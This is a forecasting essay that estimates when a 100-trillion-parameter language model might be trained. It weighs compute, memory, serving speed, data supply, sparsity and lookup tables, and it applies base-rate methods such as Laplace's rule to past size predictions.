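The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, that is 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP a month. The table bases its costs on the rent in 钛媒体's worked example, $100 million to $200 million for 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

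| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Training computation | 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Compared with Grok 4 | 2,400 times | 2.4 times |
| Compared with Epoch AI's projection for 2030 | 6 times | 1/170 |
| Time at Fairwater, end of 2027 | 22 years | 8 days |
| Rent | $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion | $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion |

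Several companies could afford the mixture of experts. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

But 100 trillion tokens may be too few to train such a model. Nesov (2026), in the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, estimates that a model with a thirtieth of its parameters active should train on about 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a model with 2 trillion active parameters would need 480 trillion tokens and 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about 12 times Grok 4's training compute. Training would still take less than six weeks at Fairwater.

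Training the dense model would take about six times as much compute as a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI expected to draw about 6 gigawatts of power. Over the same period, the larger run would draw about 36 gigawatts, close to the capacity of all American data centres in 2024. Epoch AI thought the best-equipped company might secure 8. The chips would be just as hard to pay for. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the largest training cluster will cost $200 billion in 2030 if past trends continue. The dense model would need about six such clusters.

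Has the projection for 2030 held up? Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the answer depends on the rate of growth:

- The computing power of the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, the largest run would reach 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2030, almost exactly the original projection.
- New computing capacity worldwide has been doubling every nine months, which would give 5 × 10^28 FLOP.
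- Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Continuing at that rate would give 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, enough for the dense model.

Training compute already seems to be falling behind the fivefold trend. The trend would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, though a larger one may have gone unnoticed because companies disclose less than they used to. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, in which case the mixture of experts would need no more compute than a model that already exists. That guess seems to conflict with Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, although Mythos 5 could be an exception.

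Under Chinchilla's rule, the best size for a dense model trained with 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 41 trillion parameters, so even a developer with that much compute probably shouldn't choose 100 trillion.

### Fitting it into memory

A finished model needs only its weights. At 4 bits each, 100 trillion of them take up 50 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Training takes 32 times as much memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up what a computer has to store for each parameter when it uses Adam, a popular method of adjusting the weights:

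- 2 bytes for the weight, in the low-precision form that chips use for fast arithmetic
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the latest correction
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for a running average of past gradients
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares, which controls the size of the next step

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes) for the whole model. In the simplest way of training on many chips, each chip keeps a full copy. ZeRO divides the data among the chips instead, so the cluster stores it only once.

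The table uses Nesov's figures for the memory in each type of machine. Rubin is the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell. Kyber is a larger rack planned for the later version of Rubin, so the last row is partly guesswork. A company that serves users also needs memory for the cache, which holds the model's working notes on every open conversation, so the fourth column leaves half the memory free.

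| Machine | Memory | To hold the weights | To hold the weights in half the memory | To hold the training state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H200 chips | 1.1 terabytes | About 45 | About 90 | About 1,400 |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 14 terabytes | 4 | 8 | About 115 |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20 terabytes | 3 | 5 | 80 |
| Rubin Ultra Kyber rack | 110 terabytes | 1 | 1 | 15 |

These numbers are small by the standards of 2026. According to Nesov, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 800,000 Blackwell dies, two to a chip. That is enough for roughly 5,600 racks. The training state of a hundred-trillion-parameter model would fill about 2% of their memory, leaving plenty of room for the intermediate results that the chips store temporarily during training.

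### Why more chips don't always help

*Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (Lamy-Poirier, 2021) reached the same conclusion about memory with much older hardware. A cluster of A100s, which Nvidia released in 2020, could hold a dense model of up to 280 trillion parameters if it moved some of the data to the host computers. Training that model would have taken about four years, no matter how many chips the developer bought.

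Training goes in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, combine their gradients and adjust the weights, and the next step can't begin until they have finished. More chips can process a bigger batch, but once a batch is large enough to give an accurate gradient, adding more text hardly improves the step, so the run still needs about as many steps. Researchers call this threshold the critical batch size.

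A developer can also divide each layer's arithmetic among several chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and in 2021 Nvidia's fast links joined at most 16 of them. Lamy-Poirier found that, with that limit, a dense model could have up to about 4.5 trillion parameters if training had to finish in a month, and up to about 50 trillion if it could take a year. Without the limit on fast links, the one-year maximum rose to 900 trillion.

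Nvidia's racks now join 72 chips, so this restriction has loosened. But Lamy-Poirier's trillion-parameter example used only about half a token of text per parameter, a fortieth of Chinchilla's ratio, so the dense model in the table above would take far longer to train on the same machines.

Epoch AI made a similar estimate for newer hardware and found that these unavoidable delays would cap a single run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. The lower figure is 2.5 times what the dense model would need, and money and power would limit the run before these delays did.

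Developers can't get round the limit by training for many years either. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely, because algorithms improve so fast that a lab would do better to start again with new ones. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, so growth could slow after 2027 unless labs buy chips faster.

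### How fast would it run?

Serving the model to users is harder than fitting it into a training cluster. A busy server processes many users' requests at once, and together those requests use nearly every expert, so the chips read almost all the weights on each pass.

Nesov turns this into a speed limit. Applied to a model with 100 trillion parameters on GB300 racks, the calculation goes like this:

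1. The weights take up half the memory of five racks. Each rack holds some of the model's layers, and a token passes through the racks one after another.
2. A GB300 chip needs 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so it needs 18 to read the half with the weights. Five racks take 90 milliseconds.
3. Reading the cache adds another 18 milliseconds in total, which makes 108 per pass.
4. With a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, each pass yields about three tokens. That gives about 28 tokens per second for each user.

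The real speed would be lower, because this estimate leaves out the time the chips spend on arithmetic and on sending data to each other. Nesov assumes that companies want a theoretical speed of at least 80 tokens per second, which limits a model to 27 trillion parameters on GB200 racks and 20 trillion on GB300 racks. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and writing 20,000 tokens at 28 per second would take about twelve minutes.

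This problem should ease soon. Ordinary Rubin racks have the same 20 terabytes of memory as GB300 racks but can read it all in 13 milliseconds. Five of these racks would generate 77 tokens per second, just short of the target. With Kyber racks, Nesov's limit rises to 442 trillion parameters. A commenter on the post mentions a SemiAnalysis report that Kyber will be late. For a model of 100 trillion parameters, the delay wouldn't matter much if the ordinary racks arrive on time.

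The cost of processing a user's text depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Nesov guesses that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion of these, and Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for it. If prices rose in proportion, a 100-trillion-parameter model with 2 trillion active would cost about $15 per million tokens, and a dense one, with all 100 trillion active, about $770. Plenty of businesses would pay that first price for a better model.

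### Is there enough text?

By cautious estimates, there is not enough useful text to train a dense model with 100 trillion parameters. One such estimate puts the supply at about 50 trillion tokens, which a developer can train on five times with little loss, for a total of 250 trillion. An extrapolation of Meta's results for Llama 3 suggests that the best ratio for very large dense models may be nearer 60 tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's 20. At 60 tokens per parameter, 250 trillion tokens suit a dense model of only about 4 trillion parameters, and one with 100 trillion would need 6,000 trillion tokens.

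Epoch AI is much more optimistic. It counts images, audio and video as well as text, allows for repetition, and estimates a supply equivalent to 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The low end is a fifth of what the dense model needs at Chinchilla's ratio, and the high end is ten times what it needs.

The estimates differ mostly over how much of the available material is worth training on. The web has about 500 trillion words of unique text, but developers discard most of it as junk or near-duplicates. Nobody has shown that video can replace text in such quantities, so the lower estimates seem safer to rely on. Text written by other models could make up some of the shortfall, though Epoch AI leaves it out of its range because its effect is so uncertain.

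The mixture-of-experts model, trained on 100 trillion tokens, would stay within even the cautious estimate. At Nesov's ratio it would need 480 trillion tokens, about twice that estimate.

A shortage of text can be a reason to build a larger model. A developer with too little text for its computation can repeat the text or add parameters, and Nesov assumes an even split between the two. In the post's example for 2028, a company with 2 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally train 3.7 trillion active parameters on 900 trillion tokens. But Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, which is too few by a factor of 4.5. The square root of 4.5 is 2.1, so the company uses 2.1 times as many active parameters, 7.9 trillion, and goes through the text 2.1 times. If a thirtieth of the parameters are active, the model has 240 trillion in total.

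That total depends heavily on the assumption that a thirtieth of the parameters are active. With an eighth active, the same method gives about 75 trillion parameters. Nesov's calculation also assumes a training run 40 times the size of Grok 4's. On these assumptions, the hardware of 2028 might allow a model well above 100 trillion parameters, but only if the developer chose to make it that sparse.

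### How sparse can a model usefully be?

Sparsity is the share of a model's parameters that stay inactive for each token. It is about 96% for Kimi K3 and 98% for the mixture of experts in the example. Researchers have tested whether sparsity this high helps, but only on much smaller models.

For *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), Sarkar, Tang and Zha trained models at Amazon with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion total parameters. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, sparsity and amount of training text. When the number of FLOP was the only constraint, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to 98.5%, the highest sparsity in their data.

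Real chips don't spend all their time on arithmetic. They have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results, and they work less efficiently when the experts are small and numerous. Sarkar and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed number of FLOP with what a cluster can deliver:

deliverable FLOP = theoretical maximum × share the chips achieve while training × share of the time they spend training

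The middle term depends on the model's design. With four servers of Nvidia B200 chips and five days to train, models with a sparsity above 96% couldn't complete the planned computation in time. The best design had a sparsity somewhat below the maximum, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the 98.5% model's. The team then trained models of up to 250 billion parameters, which confirmed that the design with the most useful arithmetic doesn't always make the best use of the hardware.

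A hundred-trillion-parameter model would have 4 trillion active parameters at a sparsity of 96% and 1.5 trillion at 98.5%. The example with 2 trillion falls between these figures, where the two ways of counting disagree. The practical limit could be higher in a large data centre, because four servers are a poor guide to how thousands of racks with fast links would perform. It could also be lower, because the model would be 400 times larger than any in the study.

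Nesov estimates the gain from the extra parameters using the results of *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), an earlier study of scaling laws for sparse models. In this reading, a model with an eighth of its parameters active does as well as a dense model trained with three times the computation, and a model with a thirtieth active does as well as a dense model trained with six times the computation. Reducing the active share from an eighth to a thirtieth therefore has the same effect as doubling the training computation.

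About 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP could train either Nesov's model for 2026, with 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, or the mixture of experts with 100 trillion parameters, 2 trillion of them active. If the pattern continues to models with a fiftieth of their parameters active, the larger model would perform as well as the smaller one trained with two to three times as much computation. But each copy the company runs would need ten times as much memory. At the rate data centres are growing, a lab could get the same benefit by waiting about a year and training another model of the smaller size.

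Even that gain assumes plenty of text, because sparser models need more tokens to make use of their parameters. One commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that endless gains from sparsity would be a trivial result, because with unlimited data the ideal model is a giant table that lists an answer for every question and does no computation.

### Adding a table instead of more experts

A more modest version of that table already exists. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a component that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University built to store common phrases. An ordinary language model uses several of its early layers to work out that a sequence of tokens is, for instance, the name of a city. Engram looks the sequence up:

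1. It takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text, after merging trivial variants such as capitalised words.
2. Hash functions turn each sequence into row numbers in large embedding tables. Several functions work in parallel, so two phrases that share a row in one table will probably have separate rows in the others.
3. The model fetches the rows and compares them with its own current representation of the text. The comparison gives a number between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the fetched information by it. If a phrase has a different meaning in this context, the number is close to 0 and the information has little effect.
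4. The model adds the result to its representation and carries on with the next layer.

As with a recommender's tables, extra rows cost almost no computation.

Cheng and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of parameters between experts and tables. Their models had 5.7 or 9.9 billion parameters, a tenth of them active. The models did best when the tables got 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters, which lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711 at the larger size. Loss rose again when the tables got much more than that, because tables can't replace experts for reasoning.

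In a larger test, a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a mixture-of-experts model that had the same size and used the same amount of computation. It scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and, more surprisingly, 5 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. This is probably because lookups free the early layers for other work, so extra storage may help with more than recalling facts.

The experiment most relevant to reaching 100 trillion parameters enlarged the tables while keeping the rest of the model the same. As the number of rows rose from about 258,000 to 10 million, adding up to 13 billion parameters, the loss fell along a power law with no sign of levelling off.

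The tables don't need to be in the chips' expensive memory either. A router chooses experts only when a token reaches their layer, but Engram's row numbers depend on the text alone, so the host computer can work them out in advance and fetch the rows while the chips process earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory this way and lost less than 3% of the speed. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes a shared pool of memory outside the chips. Since a small number of phrases account for most lookups, the rows for rare phrases could even be kept on disk.

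The cheapest way to build a language model with 100 trillion total parameters is probably to take a model of Kimi K3's size and add tables with 97 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these would take up 194 terabytes, about as much as Persia stored on 30 rented servers in 2021. The model would do hardly more arithmetic per token than K3. It is unknown whether it would be much better than K3. The tables would be about 7,500 times larger than the largest in the growth experiment, and a power law that holds for a 40-fold increase may not hold that far.

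### Would anyone want one?

The best argument for such a model is that it takes parameters to store rare facts, such as the side effects of an obscure drug. Li estimates model sizes by assuming that each parameter stores 2 to 4 bits. At that rate, 100 trillion parameters could store 200 to 400 trillion bits.

A hundred-trillion-parameter model may have room for nearly all the unpredictable detail in 100 trillion tokens of text, including phone numbers and typing errors. Cheng and colleagues' 9.9-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.711, which is about 2.5 bits per token if they used natural logarithms. At that rate, the part of the text that a model like theirs can't predict would come to roughly 250 trillion bits. A larger model would gain little without more text.

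Another, less specific argument is that better prediction has repeatedly brought abilities nobody planned. OpenAI reports that its models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as their loss fell below 0.8, and says this wasn't clear in advance. If the next drop in loss has similar effects, a lab might pay a great deal for it. But size is only one way to lower the loss, as GPT-4o showed.

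A larger model has to compete with further training of a smaller one. In 2025 the latter gave OpenAI better returns, so GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, which from OpenAI's point of view was "a big disaster". Epoch AI's article treats the shift to less training computation as temporary, so OpenAI's choices in 2025 are weak evidence about 2028.

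Search is a cheaper way to supply rare facts. A model that can consult a database or the web doesn't need to store the date a town was founded. An editor can also correct a database entry in seconds, whereas nobody can reliably edit a single fact in a trained network. But searching takes time, and a model searches only when something prompts it to. A doctor who knows thousands of rare diseases may recognise one from an odd symptom that a doctor with a good library might never think to look up. For work like diagnosis, search probably can't fully replace stored knowledge.

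Developers can use a large model to help train a smaller one, as Meta did with Behemoth. This technique, called distillation, strengthens the case for building a huge model even though it makes selling one less worthwhile. A lab that wanted the model only for distillation could accept 28 tokens per second, since no customer would be waiting for the answers.

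## What base rates follow, and what dates do they suggest?

A fully trained language model with 100 trillion total parameters has perhaps a 3% chance of existing by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2030 and 55% by the end of 2035. Past predictions of such models are a weak guide, because only four of the predictions have passed their deadlines. All four were wrong if only fully trained models count. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast models grow, and reasonable growth assumptions give a chance of between 4% and 34% by the end of 2030.

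### Forecasting from past cases

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He said that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own much shorter guess. The team finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

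Reference-class forecasting is a formal version of the expert's second answer. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, works out how often each outcome occurred (the base rate), and places the new case among them. This ignores the details of the plan, which are the source of most of the optimism. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, where planners deliberately skew the numbers to win approval or money. Either could explain the hardware makers' forecasts of huge models.

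Economists have studied why companies announce products early. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyses a company that may falsely announce a product to keep a rival out of the market. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treat announcements as "cheap talk", but find that they can still carry some information when a company has a reputation to protect. Both papers are theoretical, so neither gives a rate to apply to AI models. In practice, 47% of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 came out more than three months late.

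Reference class forecasting works badly with few cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, recommends using at least 20 to 30 past projects. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says the method doesn't apply to radically different designs. A hundred-trillion-parameter model has too few comparable predecessors to meet the first condition, and its design is arguably too different to meet the second. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), advises trying more than one reference class and thinking harder if they disagree.

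### Counting the claims

The counts below run to 7 December 2026. Each claim counts once, no matter how many people repeated it. A claim is undecided if its deadline hasn't passed or nobody knows the model's size.

**Dated claims of 100 trillion parameters or more** are public statements that a model of this size, or a machine to train one, would exist by a stated date or as a named product. A forecasting question qualifies if its users put the chance above 50%, which excludes Manifold's *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*. A claim about a model is a hit only if somebody finished a general-purpose model of that size in time.

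Four cases have been decided, and all were misses: Feldman's remark about GPT-4, Huang's forecast for 2023, Graphcore's computer and Matthew_Barnett's question on Metaculus. Three are still undecided: TIME's forecast of less than five years from 2023, Metaculus' median of about 1,000 trillion before 2030, and Nesov's calculation of 240 trillion for 2028.

**Developers' statements** are sizes that a developer or its chief has given since 2023 for a model the public couldn't yet use. A statement is a hit if the model then reached the public at roughly that size. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 are hits, though only K3's size can be checked. Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4.4 are misses, because neither seems to have been released publicly. Grok 4.8, Grok 5 and SpaceXAI's 10-trillion-parameter run are undecided.

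**Rumours** are press reports or unsourced claims about a model's size made before its general release. The rumour of 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is a miss. It is counted both here and among the dated claims because it spread without Feldman's name. The rumours of 10 trillion parameters for Mythos, ByteDance's model and GPT-6 are undecided, as is the rumour of 14 trillion for the numbat upload.

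| Class | Hits | Misses | Undecided | Claimed size ÷ actual size | Actual wait ÷ promised wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated claims of 100 trillion or more | 0 | 4 | 3 | About 55 | No such model has arrived |
| Developers' statements | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1, from the one size outsiders could check | About 1.9 |
| Rumours | 0 | 1 | 4 | About 55, from one case | Unknown |

The 55 in the top row is the median of three ratios: about 55 for Huang's claim, about 55 for Feldman's, and about 33 for the Metaculus question if Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters.

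The delay factor of 1.9 is also a median, taken over five models. Moonshot AI published K3's weights on time, a ratio of 1, and the three Grok models took 1.5, 1.9 and about 2 times as long as Musk had promised. Grok 5 has already taken more than 2.8 times as long as he said when he gave its size. Its final ratio is unknown, but the median will be 1.9 regardless. Leaving Grok 5 out because it isn't finished would make developers look more punctual than they are.

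The record of developers' statements is less encouraging than it looks, because a hundred-trillion-parameter model would be the largest its developer had ever made. Among the decided cases, only K3 and Behemoth were their developers' largest models to date, and one of the two was released.

### From four misses to a probability

No hits in four tries doesn't mean that the chance of a hit is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, is the usual way to get a less absurd number. It begins by treating every possible hit rate p, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. A miss has probability 1 − p, so each miss makes the high rates less credible. The average of p after n misses is

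∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For the four dated claims, this is (1/30) ÷ (1/5), or 1/6. The general rule for S hits in n trials is (S + 1)/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one extra hit and one extra miss.

So the next dated claim of a hundred-trillion-parameter model would have about a 17% chance of coming true. That number is fragile, as these alternative counts show:

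- If Romero's article, the forum post and Høiberg's tweet each count as separate claims about GPT-4, there are seven misses and the chance falls to 11%.
- If all four predictions made the same mistake, of assuming that the growth up to 2020 would continue, there is really one miss and the chance is 33%.
- If the list has overlooked one success, the chance is 2/7, or 29%.
- If test runs count, Huang and the Metaculus forecasters were right, and the chance is 50%.

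A correct forecast may well have gone unnoticed. People still tell the story of the two circles because it was so wrong, but they have little reason to repeat a correct forecast of a model's size. Undisclosed sizes make the track record even harder to judge. In December 2024, for example, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4. The forecast was clear and had a date, but nobody can score it because the companies don't publish the sizes of their models.

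For the rumours, Laplace's rule gives 1/3 from a single decided case. That figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption, so it would be silly to use it.

### From claims to years

The 17% is the chance that a claim comes true, whatever its deadline. A forecast for a particular year needs a rate per unit of time, and Laplace's rule is flawed for this purpose because its result depends on how long each trial is. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If one decade is one trial, the rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If each year is a trial, the chance for the same decade is 10/21, or 48%.

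Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, fix this with a version that doesn't depend on how one slices the time. After T years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next t years is

1 − 1/(1 + t/T) = t/(T + t).

GPT-3 came out in May 2020, so T is 6.5 years. The end of 2030 is 4.1 years away, so the chance by then is 4.1/(6.5 + 4.1), or about 38%. The same formula gives 14% by the end of 2027 and 58% by the end of 2035. Counting from August 2021, when Cerebras announced its machine, raises the 2030 figure to 43%.

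These numbers are probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the ordinary rule, counted in years, gives any new event a 50% chance of happening in the first year, which would have been an unreasonable estimate for a model 570 times larger than GPT-3. The article proposes 1/(N + M + 2) for the chance in the next year, where N is the number of years without the event and M is chosen to give a sensible starting value. With M = 18, the chance in the first year was 5%. After six years it is 1/26, and the total chance is 4% by the end of 2027, 14% by 2030 and 26% by 2035.

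A commenter on the article raises an objection in the opposite direction. These rules treat every year alike, as a rule for earthquakes might, but technology improves as chips get faster, so a failure in 2022 is weak evidence about 2030.

### How fast would models have to grow?

The growth estimate rests on three assumptions:

1. The largest finished language model has 5 trillion total parameters today. K3 has 2.8 trillion, and the rumours about closed models go up to 10 trillion.
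2. The record doubles every 18 months, with a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between 9 and 36 months.
3. Reaching 100 trillion takes 25% longer than this growth rate implies.

Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters takes 4.3 doublings. The end of 2030 is 49 months away, and subtracting the ten-month delay leaves 39 months of growth, so the record would have to double every nine months to reach 100 trillion by then. Nine months is the lower end of the two-thirds range for the doubling time. The remaining third is split equally between faster and slower growth, so the chance of reaching 100 trillion by the end of 2030 is about 16%.

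To reach a hundred trillion parameters by the end of 2035, the record would have to double only every 20 months, which has a 56% chance. To get there by the end of 2027, it would have to double every two and a half months, roughly the pace of 2018 to 2020. The chance of that is well under 1%.

The 18-month doubling time assumed here is a judgement. Kimi's doubling time was eight months, growth from GPT-4 to the rumoured size of Mythos gives 15 months, and Omdia's figure of 5% growth a year, reported by BizTechReports, means one doubling every 14 years. Erdil gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the 2025 generation. That leaves a 40% chance of a doubling time of 11 months or less, compared with 23% under the assumption here. Erdil also guessed, calling it speculation, that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason,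 would beat those with 100 trillion, because the larger ones would cost almost as much as hiring a person.

A reply in the comments on *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* argues instead that once engineers have solved the technical problems, labs will have little reason to keep total size far below what the hardware can hold, because inactive parameters add little to the running cost. On that view, models would grow in jumps as new racks arrive, and 18 months would be too slow.

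The delay is only 25%, even though developers' promised waits nearly doubled, because the growth lines run through models' actual release dates and so already include ordinary delays. Applying the full factor of 1.9 would count those delays twice. A stated plan doesn't include them, so it needs the full factor. Huawei's forecast of Chinese models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters covers two years, and multiplying that period by 1.9 moves its end to July 2030. If the largest of those models then had 20 trillion parameters and size kept doubling every 18 months, the largest model would reach 100 trillion in early 2034. That roughly agrees with the main calculation, whose middle date is January 2035.

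The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 56% |
| Largest model today has 2.8 trillion parameters | 11% | 46% |
| Largest model today has 10 trillion | 27% | 71% |
| Central doubling time is 12 months | 34% | 77% |
| Central doubling time is 30 months | 4% | 28% |
| No extra delay | 25% | 69% |
| Extra delay of 1.9 times | 5% | 33% |

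The forecast date depends most on the doubling time. Learning the true size of Mythos would help, but less than knowing whether labs still want to make their models larger.

### Would computation or hardware stop it?

There should be enough computing power to train a mixture-of-experts model of this size by 2030, since by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site alone should be able to train one in weeks. Large models may be getting easier to serve even faster than they are getting easier to train. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold.

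Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the company has unveiled multi-rack systems for Rubin Ultra and for Feynman, the generation after Rubin. If these arrive within a year or two of their planned dates, a model of 100 trillion parameters will run at an acceptable speed before 2030. The hardware check therefore doesn't change the 2030 and 2035 figures. It makes 2027 less likely, because a lab would have to start pretraining by about the middle of that year and accept a model that was slow on most of the available machines.

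Training a dense model with a hundred trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter would take 2,400 times the computation used for Grok 4, or 11.2 doublings. If the computation used in the largest training run doubles every nine months from July 2025, it will reach that level around the end of 2033. If it doubles every year, it will get there in late 2036.

A lab could finish a dense model much sooner by training it on far too little text. With 15 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × 100 trillion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10^27 FLOP. That would take two months at Fairwater at the end of 2027 and cost $10 billion to $20 billion in rent. Such a model might well work, but a lab would be unlikely to build it because the same money would buy a better mixture of experts. No known dense language model has passed 405 billion parameters since 2024 (Meta's Llama 3.1 and models built on it).

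### The combined forecast

For a completed mixture of experts, the three methods disagree in a useful way:

| Method | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in size, with delay | Under 1% | 16% | 56% |
| Sevilla and Erdil's rule | 14% | 38% | 58% |
| Laplace's rule with a 5% start | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Combined forecast | 3% | 25% | 55% |

The unweighted averages of the three methods are 23% for 2030 and 47% for 2035. The combined forecast is a little higher because none of the methods accounts for a lab going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters in one step. A lab could do this by adding enormous lookup tables to a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek's Engram does on a small scale. This forecast counts such a model if it is fully trained and does well on tests. For 2027, the growth calculation deserves more weight than the other methods because a run that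 hasn't started by next summer is unlikely to finish in time.

There have been two capacity demonstrations since May 2020, Persia and BaGuaLu. If S demonstrations occurred in a fixed period of T years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the chance of no more in the next t years as (1 + t/T) to the power of −(S + 1). The chance of another by the end of 2030 is then 77%. But the two demonstrations came within a few months of each other, and none has followed for more than four and a half years. Applying the formula only to the period since BaGuaLu, which has had no demonstrations, gives 47%. The forecast of 60% lies between these two estimates.

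A model counts as confirmed when its developer states its size on the record or publishes its weights. Moonshot AI, Meta and SpaceXAI's Musk have done this for their largest models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't, so about half of completed models would be confirmed, some only months after completion. That share should rise by 2035, because open models will have had time to catch up. Open models currently trail closed ones by six or seven months on Epoch AI's measure of hacking skills, though that lag is in ability, not size.

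| Event | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another capacity demonstration at 100 trillion or more | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Completed mixture-of-experts language model | 3% | 25% | 55% |
| Completed dense language model | Under 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Public confirmation of a completed language model | 1% | 10% | 35% |
| Public confirmation of any of these | 25% | 65% | 85% |

The figure in the bottom row is high because teams run capacity demonstrations to publish them. The next headline about a hundred-trillion-parameter model is therefore more likely to be about another test than a finished model. The figure is based on the assumption that demonstrations and completed models occur independently, which isn't quite true, since a lab planning a real model would probably test the machine first.

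### What should a new rumour change?

Suppose an anonymous account writes in January 2027 that a particular leading lab is training a model with 100 trillion parameters. Bayes' rule gives the new probability from three numbers:

- Before the post, the chance that this lab was training such a model was 1%.
- If it is, there is a 50% chance that somebody posts about it, because hundreds of people would know.
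- If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance of such a post. The figure of 100 trillion attached itself to GPT-4 and GPT-5, but apparently not to Mythos, Grok 5 or GPT-6.

Of 1,000 labs in this position, ten would be training the model, and five of those would attract a post. Of the 990 that were not training it, 198 would also attract one. Five of the 203 labs with a post would therefore be training the model, a probability of 2.5%. The post multiplies the odds by 2.5 (50%/20%), but the claim is still almost certainly false.

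A newspaper report citing several insiders would deserve more attention. If the chance of such a report is 30% when the model is real and 1% when it isn't, then among 1,000 cases, ten of them real, a report would appear in three of the real cases and about ten of the others. A report would therefore raise the probability that the model is real from 1% to about 23%.

Labs sometimes abandon training runs, so even a true report that one is under way wouldn't make its completion certain. If a run that is under way has a 60% chance of finishing by 2030, the newspaper report raises the forecast for that year from 25% to about 33%, and the anonymous post raises it to 26% at most.

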